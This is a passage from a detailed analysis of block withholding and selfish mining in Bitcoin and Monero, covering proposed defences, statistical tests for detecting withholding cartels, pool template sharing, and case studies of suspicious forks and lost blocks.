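A victim might find it easier to identify the attacking pool than the accounts it uses. An infiltrating pool receives part of the victim's income, so its members' pay should rise and fall with the victim's luck. *An Eye for an Eye* proposes placing a few machines in every rival pool to look for this pattern. In simulations based on a month of hash rate data, an attack with 0.5 percent of the network's hash power made pay vary about 85 to 177 times as much as usual at ViaBTC and 22 to 36 times as much at BTC.com.

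This test works only if the attacking pool passes its actual income on to members. The pattern would not appear in a pool that pays a fixed price per share, or in one whose owner keeps the proceeds. Since the largest pools now offer per-share pay, the test would probably miss many attackers.

### Rules that would stop infiltration

Infiltration is possible because a miner can tell a full block from an ordinary share. Rosenfeld proposed "oblivious shares" to change this. The pool operator would choose a secret number and put its hash in the block header. A solution would have to pass two tests:

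- The hash of the header must be below an easy target. The miner can check this and submits every solution that passes as a share.
- The hash of that result combined with the secret number must be below a harder target. Only the operator can check this.

The miner would no longer know which shares were blocks, and so couldn't discard the valuable ones. But Kwon and colleagues consider this impractical because it would change Bitcoin's rules for what counts as a valid block, and existing mining hardware might stop working. They note that Eyal and Sirer proposed a more compatible two-step puzzle, but it would add costs for pools and inconvenience solo miners, who don't need the protection.

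Both designs would also give operators a new way to cheat. An operator could throw away 5 percent of the blocks that members found and profit from the lower difficulty by mining alone elsewhere. Members would take a long time to notice.

A pool could pay a bonus to the member who submits a full block, which would require no change to Bitcoin itself. To deter ordinary infiltration by an attacker with a fraction α of the hash power, the bonus must be at least a fraction α of the block reward. To deter an attacker with 20 percent, the pool would have to reserve a fifth of every block reward for the finder, and small miners would again depend on luck for a fifth of their income.

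Fork-after-withholding requires a larger bonus, because the infiltrator sometimes collects it too. The formula from Kwon and colleagues for a bonus that deters any attacker with less than half the hash power is:

bonus ≥ 1/[2(1 − c(1 − P))]

P is the pool's apparent share of the hash power, and c is the highest probability that a hidden block wins. A pool with P = 0.2 would need a bonus of 83 percent if c were 0.5, and a bonus larger than the entire reward if c were above 0.625.

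An operator could also set traps by giving members work with a known solution and seeing who fails to submit it. Rosenfeld called this a "pop quiz" and thought it would miss too many cheats and accuse too many honest miners. A convincing trap also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to find a solution as rare as a real block. Joining fees or delayed pay would make it costlier to keep replacing accounts, but honest miners value being able to switch pools freely.

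The remaining option is to admit only people the operator trusts. Eyal thinks the threat of infiltration might be good for Bitcoin if it pushed miners into small private pools. Courtois and Bahack also recommend trusted members, but they warn that a pool can be too small for its operator to notice a cheat. A pool that averages 18 blocks a year has a standard deviation of about four, so its operator could mistake the loss of several blocks to an infiltrator for bad luck.

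## What statistical tests of the blockchain can and cannot reveal

A pool that suspects infiltrators can compare the blocks it finds with the shares its members submit. Outsiders who suspect a withholding cartel cannot see those shares, so they can only examine who found each block, when it reached the network and whether it went stale.

Plain selfish mining leaves plenty of evidence in that record. The table compares Bitcoin today with Bitcoin under attack by the 40 percent group from earlier examples. The group loses every tie, and its attack has not yet lowered the difficulty. Figures without a source are new calculations from Eyal and Sirer's model.

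| Trace | Honest mining | 40% group withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Stale blocks | About one a week | 42 a day |
| Losing branches of two or more blocks | About one every three years | Almost four a day |
| Consecutive blocks that appear within a second of each other | One pair every four days | At least nine pairs a day |
| Chance that the group's block is followed by another of its own | 48%, its share of the main chain | 77% |

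The baselines for stale blocks and long forks are rough estimates by Anthony Towns, who commented in b10c's thread *Two block reorg at height 941880* (2026).

### Counting stale blocks

Göbel, Keeler and colleagues (2015), in *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics*, proposed monitoring the number of stale blocks to detect block withholding. They modelled a pool with 10 percent of the hash power on a network that finds six blocks an hour. News of a block takes 12.6 seconds on average to travel between the pool and the other miners, but travels instantly within each group. When two branches tie, the other miners do not build on the pool's branch.

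This network produces about 0.53 stale blocks a day if the pool mines honestly and about 10.8 if it withholds blocks. Withholding also raises the share of time that the pool and the other miners spend working on rival branches one block long, from 0.4 to 7.5 percent. The published count excludes the blocks that outsiders lose when the pool is two or more blocks ahead, which would add about 1.3 a day.

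The model's figure for honest mining is too low to serve as a baseline for the real network, which produced two or three stale blocks a day at the time. Göbel and colleagues attribute the gap to delays among honest miners, which the model ignores. They also simulated 1,000 miners with delays between all of them. With an average delay of 10 seconds, honest mining produced 2.34 forks a day, and a large withholding pool raised the number about tenfold.

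Accidental forks are now so rare that the test is much more sensitive than it was in 2015. The same 10 percent pool would now raise the number of stale blocks from one a week to about 85. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* applies a similar idea to Monero, looking for runs of consecutive hours with many stale blocks.

Observers miss some stale blocks, however. Towns's node received none of one pool's competing blocks until they had won, and he suggested that short forks might be much more common than the records indicate. *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) describes a collection of more than 2,200 recovered stale and orphan blocks going back to 2011, many of which left no lasting trace on Bitcoin's network. They survive in the records of currencies such as Namecoin, whose miners can reuse their Bitcoin work and store the Bitcoin header as proof. *Recovering pre-2015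 Bitcoin stale blocks from merged-mined chains* (2026) links 88.5 percent of the blocks in the Namecoin data to named pools, which should help researchers check whether small pools lose more blocks than large ones.

Comparisons of stale block counts across many years are unreliable because better monitoring also raises the count. A jump from one stale block a week to dozens a day, recorded by the same nodes, would be much harder to attribute to better monitoring.

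### Long forks and clusters of forks

A single odd fork is weak evidence of withholding. If one block in 1,000 has a rival and forks are independent, two in a row should happen about once in a million blocks, or once every 19 years. Towns put the actual rate of two-block forks at about one in 150,000 blocks, and wondered whether delays in sending work to machines inside pools could explain the difference. *OpenSats Work-Log 10* reports stale blocks at two neighbouring positions in the chain in May 2026, the first such case b10c had seen.

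The pattern of many forks is more informative. A block's height is its position in the chain, and a height "splits" if two rival blocks occupy it. In a simple model of an honest network, each height has the same chance of splitting, regardless of whether earlier heights split. Bahrani and Weinberg (2023), in *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, prove that plain selfish mining breaks this pattern, whether the group wins every tie or loses every tie.

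For the 40 percent group, the chance that a height splits is:

- 40 percent if the previous height didn't split
- 16 percent if the previous height split but the one before it didn't
- at least 64 percent if the previous two heights both split

The chance is so high after two splits because the group must have been three blocks ahead to cause them, and it probably still has a lead.

Average fork length alone is a cruder test. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable*, describe simulations that associate selfish mining with a mean fork height above two. If fork height means the length of the losing branch, this test would miss the 40 percent group, whose forks average 1.8 blocks, and would catch only groups with more than about 41 percent of the hash power.

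### Runs of blocks by one pool

An honest pool's chance of finding the next block is its hash power share, h, whoever found the last one. In N blocks, the expected number of runs of at least k blocks is about:

N × (1 − h) × hᵏ

In a day of 144 blocks, a pool with 20 percent of the hash power should average 0.18 runs of four or more consecutive blocks, or about one every five days. If the blocks of two such pools are counted together, they should form 2.2 of these runs a day, even if the pools have never communicated. Only an eighth of the four-block runs would come from a single pool. If the two pools withheld blocks together, there would be about six runs of four or more in every 144 blocks of the main chain.

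Long runs of consecutive blocks are normal for a large group of miners, so an observer has to compare them with the runs that honest miners of the same combined size would produce.

Li, Campajola and Tessone (2022), in *Twisted by the Pools*, built a test on this idea and applied it to five currencies, using data up to the end of 2020. They published an expanded version as *Statistical detection of selfish mining in proof-of-work blockchain systems* (2024). The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that a miner finds each block with a fixed probability equal to its share of blocks in that period, regardless of who found the other blocks.

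The researchers divided each chain into periods of roughly 5,000 blocks and counted how often the same miner found two blocks in a row. A miner with a 30 percent share should have about 450 such pairs, and more than 491 would be suspicious at the usual 5 percent level. They then adjusted the results for the large number of miners tested.

To look for cartels, they repeated the test on every pair of miners, treating each pair as a single miner. They classed a pair as a possible cartel if it failed the test but neither miner failed it alone.

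| Currency | Period | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Month | Two suspicious pairs of pools |
| Litecoin | Week | One suspicious pair |
| Monacoin | Five days | About half of miners failed in every period they were active; many linked pairs |
| Ethereum | Day | Some miners failed, especially at launch and in 2018; many pairs |
| Bitcoin Cash | Month | Several miners failed, most in November 2018; the four largest pools were all linked to each other |

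The Bitcoin result is weak evidence of a cartel. If Li and colleagues adjusted each month's results separately, the adjusted test could produce a false alarm in up to 5 percent of months, or about seven of the 144, even if every pool was honest. Two suspicious pairs would be stronger evidence if the same pools had failed the test month after month.

Monacoin suffered a reported selfish mining attack between May 13 and 15, 2018, which caused about $90,000 in damage. But the number of suspicious miners peaked later, in June and July, and it's hard to believe that half of all miners persistently used a strategy that usually loses money for small miners. Li and colleagues suggest that some miners may not act rationally, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

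### How honest miners can fail the test

The test assumes that a miner's hash power stays constant throughout each period. Suppose a pool has no hash power for the first half of a month and 10 percent for the second. Its average share is 5 percent, but whenever it finds a block, its chance of finding the next is 10 percent. It will have twice as many consecutive pairs as the test predicts without hiding any blocks. Bitcoin Cash pools can easily produce this pattern by switching machines to Bitcoin and back.

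Wrong labels have a similar effect. The Monacoin and Ethereum data identify miners only by payment address. A miner who used a new address each day would appear in a five-day period as five miners, each active for one day and each with about five times the expected number of pairs. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in Monacoin by grouping addresses that had funded the same transaction. More than 46 percent of miners still failed in every period, but the method can't link addresses that the owner never spends from together.

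A pool also has a head start after finding a block, because it can begin work on the next one while others are still waiting to hear. If the others are d seconds behind, the pool's chance of finding the next block rises from h to about:

h + h(1 − h) × d/600

With a ten-second network delay, a pool with 30 percent of the mining power has a 30.35 percent chance of finding the block after its own, which adds about five pairs of consecutive blocks in 5,000 blocks. Bahrani and Weinberg also note that a pool works on its own block in an accidental fork, so that block is more likely to survive if the same pool finds the next one. Both effects are small in Bitcoin but could matter more in currencies with faster blocks. The 2024 version of the study compares its results for Monacoin, Ethereum and Bitcoin Cash with simulated honest mining that includes network delays, and finds that delays should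 produce only a few suspicious miners.

### The March 2026 analysis

The problem of changing hash power came up again in sorukumar's *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts*, an analysis of Bitcoin blocks since 2021 that was published on March 30, 2026. It found that Foundry had 33 runs of seven or more blocks, when a pool with its average share of 24 percent should have had about ten.

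A reply pointed out that Foundry's first such run was in November 2022, when the pool's share was already close to 30 percent. The formula raises the share to the seventh power, so going from 24 to 30 percent makes a run of seven more than four times as likely. When sorukumar repeated the calculation with a 30 percent share from November 2022 onwards, the ratio of observed to expected runs fell from 3.17 to 1.19. About 27 runs would be normal for a pool of that size, and luck could easily account for 33.

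The original analysis also found that F2Pool had 6.69 times as many long runs as expected, but F2Pool had only one such run, and the expected number was 0.15. An honest pool would have about a 14 percent chance of at least one long run.

Several smaller pools seemed unusually likely to find two blocks in a row. SpiderPool did so 2.70 times as often as its average share predicted, SecPool 2.58 times and Poolin 2.31 times. sorukumar suggested that these pools benefited from a head start, but the head start would have to be at least 13 minutes to produce effects that large. A reply to sorukumar gave a better explanation for SpiderPool, whose hash power had varied greatly over the period, and recommended comparing each month's blocks with that month's share.

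sorukumar was also suspicious of hundreds of cases in which the same pool found two blocks within 30 seconds. But about 4.9 percent of all gaps between blocks should be that short. Foundry alone had 67,531 blocks in the data, so it should have had roughly 1,000 such pairs. A count of hundreds is suspicious only if it is high for the pools concerned.

### Selfish mining that looks like a slow network

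All these tests look for plain selfish mining, but a group that expects to be watched could use a different strategy. Bahrani and Weinberg designed a strategy that is "undetectable" to an observer who sees every published block, including stale ones, and knows which earlier block each one extends, but doesn't know who made the blocks or when they appeared. Undetectable here means that the resulting tree of blocks has exactly the same statistical pattern as one produced by honest miners on a slightly slower network.

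The group achieves this by giving up part of its lead. It chooses a target rate of splits, β, and handles each height as follows:

1. If outsiders find the first block there, the height doesn't split.
2. If the group finds it first but needs it immediately to win a race at the previous height, the group publishes it at once, and the height doesn't split.
3. If the group can safely keep the block hidden, it makes a random choice. With probability β/P, it holds the block until outsiders publish a rival, which splits the height. Otherwise, it publishes the block as soon as the previous one is public.

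P is the probability, given what has happened so far, that the group will find a block at that height and be able to hide it safely. The chance of a split is therefore P × β/P = β, whatever happened at earlier heights.

For the 40 percent group, P has the values listed earlier for plain selfish mining, in which the group splits every height it safely can. If the target is 1 percent, the clusters disappear when the group holds back 2.5 percent of its safe blocks after a height that didn't split, 6.25 percent after a single split and about 1.6 percent after two.

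### Why the disguise needs 38.2 percent

Bahrani and Weinberg show that the group's revenue share is:

α + β × [w − (1 − α)]

Here w is the fraction of split heights that the group wins. The group profits only if w is greater than 1 − α. When splits are rare, it usually has just one hidden block at stake and loses only if outsiders find the next two blocks, so w is about 1 − (1 − α)². The condition becomes:

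(1 − α)² < α

This holds when α exceeds (3 − √5)/2, about 38.2 percent. Bahrani and Weinberg confirmed numerically that the same share is enough on networks that already have accidental forks. If the group imitates a much slower network, the requirement falls to 35.86 percent, but about one block height in eight would then have a fork. Both figures assume that the group loses every tie. If it wins every tie, the disguised strategy is profitable for a group of any size.

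Two 20 percent pools that shared their blocks could therefore use the disguise, though they would have to agree on every random choice as well as on when to publish. They would gain little. At a target fork rate of 1 percent, Bahrani and Weinberg's lower bound puts their combined revenue at 40.04 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for plain selfish mining. The gain over their normal 40 percent is roughly one block every two weeks, and forks would still be ten times as frequent as they are today. If the pools split 16 percent of heights, the most the method allows at their size, the lower bound rises to only 41.6 percent.

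So the result undermines the argument that every profitable form of withholding must leave a suspicious pattern of forks, but it does not show that a cartel could secretly collect the large gains of plain selfish mining.

### What an observer can learn from timing

An observer who also measures network delays has more evidence about what causes forks. A fork rate of 1 percent would normally mean that miners hear about blocks around six seconds late. In March 2026, 15 of b10c's monitoring nodes received the header of an AntPool block within a second of each other, and all had the full block within 3.4 seconds. If forks became much more common while blocks travelled as fast as before, a slow network would not convincingly explain the increase.

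The order in which rival blocks arrive may also suggest withholding. In an accidental fork, two miners find blocks without knowing about each other, so either block may be published first. A withholding group publishes its block only after hearing about the rival. One such case means nothing, but if the same pool's block came second in dozens of forks, observers would have good reason to suspect that pool.

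A hidden block is also likely to look old when it is released. Each header contains a timestamp, which the miner must choose before finding the block and can't change afterwards. The 40 percent group would wait an average of 17 minutes for outsiders to find a rival block, whereas b10c cites average gaps of 12 to 21 seconds between an ordinary block's timestamp and its arrival. The group could put a later time in the header, but it wouldn't know how long it was going to wait. The hidden block would also contain none of the transactions sent during the wait.

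Timestamps are poor evidence in a single case. Bitcoin accepts blocks whose timestamps are well off, and mining machines sometimes change the timestamp to have another header to try. *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) examines two competing blocks that the pool probably found about 0.8 seconds apart, although their timestamps differ by nine seconds. Arrival times recorded by many independent nodes are more reliable because the miner doesn't choose them.

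Bahrani and Weinberg accept that imitating natural timing would be difficult and perhaps impossible. But they warn that it would be a weakness if timestamp evidence could damage a currency's value, because timestamps are easy to manipulate.

### A cartel with several names

Tests based on stale blocks and forks don't use pool names, so they work equally well against one pool and against several that share a branch. Tests based on runs can work less well against several pools, because blocks from the same private branch may carry different names.

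Suppose the 40 percent group consists of equal pools that share every block immediately and put their own names on the blocks they find. In 5,000 blocks of the main chain, an observer would count:

| Whose blocks the observer counts | Consecutive pairs expected from honest mining | Pairs with withholding | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 1,170 | 1,865 | 18 |
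| One of two 20% pools | 292 | 466 | 9 |
| One of ten 4% pools | 12 | 19 | 2 |
| Two of the ten 4% pools together | 47 | 75 | 4 |

A test of individual pools could miss a cartel of ten small ones, but testing them two at a time might reveal it. If two large pools formed a cartel, each would fail the test alone, so Li and colleagues' rule would classify them as two separate selfish miners and not as a cartel.

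An observer could test larger groups, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Twenty pools can form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five, and each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. A better approach is to choose a suspected group for some other reason and then test it on new data.

Two blocks published together under different pool names can also reveal a cartel. About nine times a day, the two 20 percent pools publish the last two blocks of a hidden lead together. In about half of these cases, one pool found the first block and its partner found the second. The partner must have known about the first block before it was public, which an honest competitor could not have.

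Such a case would not prove that two companies had made a deal, because one operator may write the block templates for several pools, as b10c concluded about AntPool and four others. A careful cartel could also put unfamiliar names and addresses on its hidden blocks, so observers would know that somebody was withholding blocks but not who.

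## Pool concentration and suspicious events in Bitcoin

Bitcoin has so few large pools that two of them would be enough for a withholding cartel. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists who found the 1,008 blocks up to height 969,910, about a week's worth in early October 2026:

| Pool | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 268 | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 212 | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 165 | 16.4% |
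| ViaBTC | 99 | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | 71 | 7.0% |
| SecPool | 42 | 4.2% |
| MARA Pool | 38 | 3.8% |
| Luxor | 35 | 3.5% |
| OCEAN | 29 | 2.9% |
| All others | 49 | 4.9% |

A cartel that loses every tie needs about a third of the hash power. Foundry could reach that with any one of the next four pools, though only just with SpiderPool. Foundry and AntPool together have 47.6 percent, which would earn them 79 percent of all revenue under Eyal and Sirer's formula. With F2Pool they would have a majority. (These combinations, and other figures below without a source, are new calculations.)

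Pools' shares change quickly. In May 2026, Foundry had 31.6 percent and AntPool 15.3 percent, according to Hashrate Index. Luck typically shifts the share of a pool this size by a little over one percentage point in a week, so most of AntPool's rise must come from additional machines. A cartel that started with a margin of a few percentage points could lose it within months.

### GHash.IO's majority

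In June 2014, GHash.IO, a mining pool run by the company CEX.io, held about 55 percent of the hash power for about 24 hours, according to Hacking Distributed, after two shorter periods above 50 percent.

Freedom to Tinker's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) considered two reasons why the dominance of that pool, GHash, might not matter. If GHash started to cheat, it would destroy the value of its own income, and its miners could leave. The threat of miners leaving is weaker than it looks, because GHash could use some of the proceeds from cheating to pay them to stay.

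Hacking Distributed also pointed out that a majority pool could cheat in ways that are hard to detect. It could keep mining on the previous block for 13 seconds after a competitor published a new one and, if it found a replacement, blame slow relay. A pool with 55 percent of the mining power would find a replacement within 13 seconds for about 1.2 percent of its competitors' blocks.

In a comment on the Freedom to Tinker article, Gordon Mohr argued that public figures on pool size were the wrong numbers to watch, because one owner could spread its machines over several pool names. He added that pools have small staffs who know how to contact each other, so a few pools could coordinate in private and form a majority that no public table would show. Mohr expected any abuse to leave obvious evidence, such as stale blocks, and said nobody had seen any. He wondered whether a few operators with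 large holdings of bitcoin had tacitly formed a "cartel for fairness" that froze out misbehaving pools.

### Comparing the templates that pools send out

Tables like the one above rely on the names and payment addresses that pools put in their blocks. The jobs that pools send to their members provide separate evidence, and anyone who can open a pool account can record them.

The job a pool sends to a mining machine contains a series of hashes called Merkle branches instead of a list of the block's transactions. The machine combines these branches with the pool's payment transaction to produce a single hash for the block header. The first branch stands for one transaction, the second for the next two, the third for the next four and so on, so 12 branches can cover about 4,000 transactions. Two pools that send the same branches have chosen the same transactions in the same order.

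The open-source developer b10c (2024), in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools*, turned this into a score:

similarity = sum of (1/2)^(1 + l − i) over every position i where the branches match

Here l is the number of branches in the shorter list. Later branches count more because they cover more transactions. If only the first seven of ten branches match, the score is about 12.5 percent. The score can miss a relationship because even a small change in transaction order makes the branches differ.

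b10c applied the score to 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations, recorded between June and September 2024. Two pools that probably ran ordinary, well-connected nodes scored 1 percent. AntPool and Poolin scored 99 percent, AntPool and BTC.com 98 percent, and Braiins and Ultimus 89 percent. Braiins and AntPool scored 32 percent, which b10c thought could come from two directly connected nodes that give priority to the same low-fee transactions.

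Pools also changed template suppliers. In June 2024, BTC.com switched for about a day to the template used by Braiins and Ultimus. In August, Binance Pool stopped sending SpiderPool's template and started sending AntPool's.

mainnet.observer's *AntPool &amp; Friends* lists 11 pools that it assumes belong to the group, including Poolin, Braiins, Ultimus, Binance Pool, SecPool, Luxor and CloverPool (formerly BTC.com). The first ones probably joined around the third quarter of 2022. Many kept their own names and payment addresses, so the blockchain alone doesn't reveal the relationship. The site puts the group at about 40 percent of the hash power in May 2024 and gives a general figure of over a third.

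In the October 2026 table, the listed members found 320 blocks, or 31.7 percent. Luck in a single week could explain the difference from a third, but uncertainty about membership matters more. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) includes Luxor only because of template similarities, and without Luxor the group's share would be 28.3 percent. b10c leaves out SpiderPool for lack of evidence, and adding it would bring the group's share to 38.8 percent.

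Counting template producers instead of pool names makes Bitcoin look much more concentrated. b10c found in April 2025 that six producers made more than 95 percent of blocks, whereas the six largest pools had less than 65 percent in May 2017. The same method gives six producers 95.3 percent of blocks in the October 2026 table. Foundry and AntPool's group together had 58.3 percent, so two operators would be enough for a majority.

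The number of pool names can also fall without any change in who writes the block templates. Binance announced that it would close its pool on November 10, 2026 (NewsBTC, *Binance Pool To Close November 10, Giving Bitcoin Miners Weeks To Move*, 2026).

### Payout insurance

The most likely reason small pools use AntPool's templates is insurance against bad luck, although this is an inference from how the pools pay their members. Under full pay-per-share (FPPS), the operator bears the loss when the pool finds fewer blocks than expected. Solo Satoshi, a seller of mining equipment, lists AntPool, Luxor and Binance Pool among the pools that use FPPS and gives typical fees of 2 to 3 percent.

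Under Rosenfeld's formula, a pool that charges a 2 percent fee needs a reserve of about 540 bitcoins, whatever its size. Foundry, at its October rate, earns that much in block rewards in four and a half days. Braiins, which finds 12 blocks a week, needs more than three months, and would need about 14 years to build the reserve from fees alone.

A small pool can avoid the problem by passing its members' work to AntPool for a steady payment and keeping a cut. AntPool then collects the block rewards and bears the risk of bad luck. This would fit a report by the blockchain analyst mononautical, which b10c cites, that rewards from AntPool, Braiins, Binance Pool and SecPool were spent in the same transaction. But the transaction also included rewards from F2Pool, which builds its own templates, so pools can evidently have financial ties without sharing templates.

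None of this requires an agreement to withhold blocks, and b10c stresses that the similarities don't prove that one entity controls the pools. But shared templates would make withholding easier to organise, because AntPool could have the smaller pools' machines mine on a private branch without first negotiating with their operators. The operators would still see the hidden block's hash in the jobs they passed on, and so would any researcher with a pool account.

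The pools in AntPool's group don't always work on the same block. On August 24, 2026, SpiderPool published two blocks at the same height, which reached one node 0.36 seconds apart. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, b10c (2026) noticed that the group's pools were divided between the two blocks, and suspected that Poolin and AntPool got their templates from different nodes. A similar split during a withholding attack would make the group's machines compete with each other.

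### Invalid jobs in December 2024 and March 2025

On four occasions, pools in AntPool's group told their members to mine blocks that the network would have rejected. Each time, one of the group's blocks appeared to be in a race with another pool's:

| Date | Rival pool | Fate of the group's block | When AntPool sent valid work again |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | ViaBTC | Lost | After 17 seconds |
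| December 10, 2024 | F2Pool | Won | After at least 16 seconds |
| December 20, 2024 | ViaBTC | Lost | After 22 seconds |
| March 1, 2025 | Foundry | Lost, and the network never received it | Not before Foundry found the next block, about 35 seconds into the race |

The jobs were for empty blocks, which contain no fees and can pay only the fixed reward of 3.125 bitcoins. On December 6, AntPool sent a correct job, then replaced it 0.3 seconds later with one that claimed 3.2846 bitcoins.

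boerst, who runs the monitoring site stratum.work, noticed the March jobs and suggested either "glitchy template code" or a failed attempt at selfish mining. The second idea was reasonable, because several pools were building on a block that nobody else seemed to have.

b10c found the three earlier cases and concluded that the cause was a bug. In each of them, the excessive payment exactly matched the one in AntPool's last job for the previous block, so the software had probably reused an old value. The December blocks had also spread through the network normally. And withholding would have been pointless with these jobs, since any block the machines found would have been invalid.

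The explanation is less complete for March, when the payment didn't match AntPool's last published job. b10c suggests that the software had updated the value internally without publishing it, and that the missing block spread poorly because the group found it slightly after Foundry's.

The bug is better evidence of shared software than of withholding. On December 6, AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool all claimed the same wrong amount. Braiins and Ultimus both claimed a different wrong amount, 0.00005606 bitcoins higher. This split matches the pairings in the template comparison and suggests that the group had at least two sources of templates.

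AntPool's behaviour in ordinary forks is also evidence against a secret strategy. When two blocks tie, a pool that mined one of them does best to keep mining on it, because its chance of finding the next block is the same on either branch, but on its own branch it would collect two rewards instead of one. *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks* (b10c, 2024) records three forks in which AntPool started on its own block and then switched to the rival's, which a pool using Eyal and Sirer's strategy would never do.

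Foundry behaved differently. In another 2024 fork, it began on AntPool's block, moved to its own after about 30 seconds and won both rewards.

### The two-block reorganization of March 23, 2026

Foundry's habit of returning to its own blocks is important for understanding the most suspicious fork of 2026. AntPool and ViaBTC had extended the public chain by two blocks when Foundry replaced both with a branch of three. Foundry then extended its run to seven blocks.

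The times below are in UTC and come from node logs, a monitor that records block announcements, and jobs that a Foundry member shared with b10c:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:49:54 | AntPool's block at height 941881 spreads, and Foundry gives its members work on top of it |
| 15:49:55 | Foundry moves its members to its own block at the same height |
| 15:49:57 | The monitor first hears of Foundry's block, which only 36 peers announce, compared with 9,914 for AntPool's |
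| 15:51:47 | ViaBTC's block at height 941882 spreads, and Foundry gives its members work on top of it |
| 15:51:49 | Foundry moves its members to its own second block |
| 15:55:00 | Foundry finds a third block, and most nodes soon switch to its branch |

Zawy12, a commenter in b10c's discussion thread, thought everything pointed to deliberate selfish mining. Several nodes first received the header of Foundry's first block just after ViaBTC's block appeared. Foundry's second and third blocks arrived together, once Foundry was ahead. Outsiders also couldn't check what Foundry had been working on, because boerst had never managed to get a working account there.

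The monitor's record shows that someone was announcing Foundry's first block three seconds after AntPool's and almost two minutes before ViaBTC's, so Foundry had not kept it secret. It failed to spread because a node running Bitcoin Core, the standard node software, stores a second block of the same height but doesn't announce it to its peers. A block that arrives second therefore rarely gets past the pool's immediate neighbours. b10c recreated the race with four test nodes and got the same result.

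The shared jobs are stronger evidence. A pool that was hiding a block would already have its members working on it. Foundry instead spent about a second on each rival block before switching to its own. One of its machines was probably still finishing an old job when the rival block arrived, and that job produced a valid block. AntPool and ViaBTC were unlucky that this happened twice in a row, but forks of this length occur every few years. The run of seven is even less remarkable, since a pool with 30 percent of the hash power should have about eight such runs a year.

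The evidence still has two gaps. The jobs come from a single anonymous member. None of the node logs in the thread shows Foundry's second block before 15:55:01, so the claim that Foundry published it promptly is an inference from how such blocks normally spread. The block timestamps, which put Foundry's first two blocks 12 and 6 seconds after their rivals, are too imprecise to settle the matter.

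Some nodes didn't switch to Foundry's branch until 16:05, which looked odd at first. A faulty program had announced Foundry's block to them without delivering it, and Bitcoin Core waits ten minutes before requesting the block from another peer.

The developer Mark "Murch" Erhardt agreed with b10c that Foundry had probably found its blocks slightly late and then sensibly mined on them. Zawy12 replied that a pool could delay its messages deliberately and make it look accidental. That can't be ruled out from one fork, but Foundry had at most about a third of the hash power and hardly any help from other miners, so selfish mining would at best have broken even.

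### Foundry's missing blocks

Namecoin, RSK and Fractal Bitcoin sometimes preserve Bitcoin blocks that the Bitcoin network never received, because they let miners reuse their Bitcoin work. This is called merged mining:

1. The pool puts a reference to a draft block of the second currency inside its Bitcoin template.
2. Its members mine as usual.
3. If a hash meets the second currency's easier target, the pool submits the Bitcoin header there as proof of work.
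4. The second blockchain stores the header, even if the Bitcoin block goes nowhere.

Anyone can later check whether a stored header also met Bitcoin's harder target. If it did but the block isn't in Bitcoin's main chain, the miner lost a full solution. The merge mining monitor runs this check on six active blockchains and 17 recovered data sets.

It turned up 20 lost Foundry blocks from a period of about 20 hours on September 11 and 12, 2025. No other pool lost any in that time. Foundry found 20 of the 113 blocks in the main chain, or 18 percent, when its normal share was about 29 percent. With the lost blocks included, it had found 40 of 133, or 30 percent. Its machines were working normally, but half of their blocks had disappeared.

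The lost blocks were at 16 different heights. Foundry won at one of these with another block, so it missed 15 rewards, worth about 46.9 bitcoins before fees.

Foundry's 20 lost blocks do not fit selfish mining, although their timestamps resemble withholding. Eighteen had timestamps 2 to 27 minutes earlier than the blocks that replaced them, so these were not close races. But every lost block built on a public block, and none built on another lost block. A selfish miner would have extended its hidden blocks and released them to defeat rivals. Foundry did neither, and it lost money.

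Infiltrators are also an unlikely cause. An infiltrator discards a winning share before the pool sees it, so the pool couldn't have submitted the header to RSK or Fractal Bitcoin. Foundry's system evidently received these solutions and then failed to get the blocks onto the Bitcoin network. A separate archive of block announcements contained none of the blocks. The software that submits blocks may have had a fault, or the blocks may have broken one of Bitcoin's rules. Foundry's members probably noticed nothing, because the pool pays per share.

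### What monitors could still miss

A withholding cartel would be harder to hide than the 20 blocks that vanished without anyone noticing at the time, because it profits by making outsiders' blocks stale, and the outsiders publish theirs. A cartel with 40 percent of the mining power that lost every tie would make about 34 outsider blocks stale a day before difficulty adjusted. Monitors would record many of these even if the cartel never revealed its own lost blocks. Nothing in Bitcoin's record resembles this pattern, which is strong evidence that no large cartel has withheld blocks for weeks in recent years.

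A brief trial would be much harder to spot. The same group would cause fewer than two stale blocks in an hour, so a week with one such hour could look ordinary. The group would also lose money, because difficulty wouldn't have time to fall.

Pools could be infiltrating each other without leaving a trace in these records, since the discarded blocks reach neither Bitcoin nor a merge-mined chain. Monitors would also miss pools that had agreed to withhold blocks but had not yet started.

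## Qubic's 2025 withholding campaign against Monero

Nothing in Bitcoin's record looks like a large withholding cartel, but in 2025 a project called Qubic openly tried selfish mining on Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. One coordinator directed many miners' machines, so Qubic was not a cartel of independent pools. Like a Bitcoin cartel, though, it had to attract enough hash power, keep everyone working on the same hidden block and stop outsiders from learning about that block.

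The two networks differ in four important ways:

| | Bitcoin | Monero |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between blocks | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Difficulty | Changes every two weeks or so | Changes frequently, based on about a day of recent blocks |
| Hardware | Specialised machines that can only mine | Ordinary computer processors |
| Who found a block | Most pools use a known name or address | Hidden, because each reward goes to a one-time address |

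A withholding group on Monero therefore waits about a day, rather than weeks, for difficulty to fall. It can also recruit people who have never mined Monero, and they can use their computers for other things if the currency collapses.

### Paying miners to switch

Sergey Ivancheglo, who co-founded the cryptocurrency IOTA, leads Qubic. The project paid miners in its own token, QUBIC. It sold the Monero they mined, bought QUBIC with the proceeds and destroyed those tokens to make the rest scarcer. In a June press release, Qubic (2025) advertised a daily profit of $3.13 per processor, compared with $0.64 for mining Monero directly.

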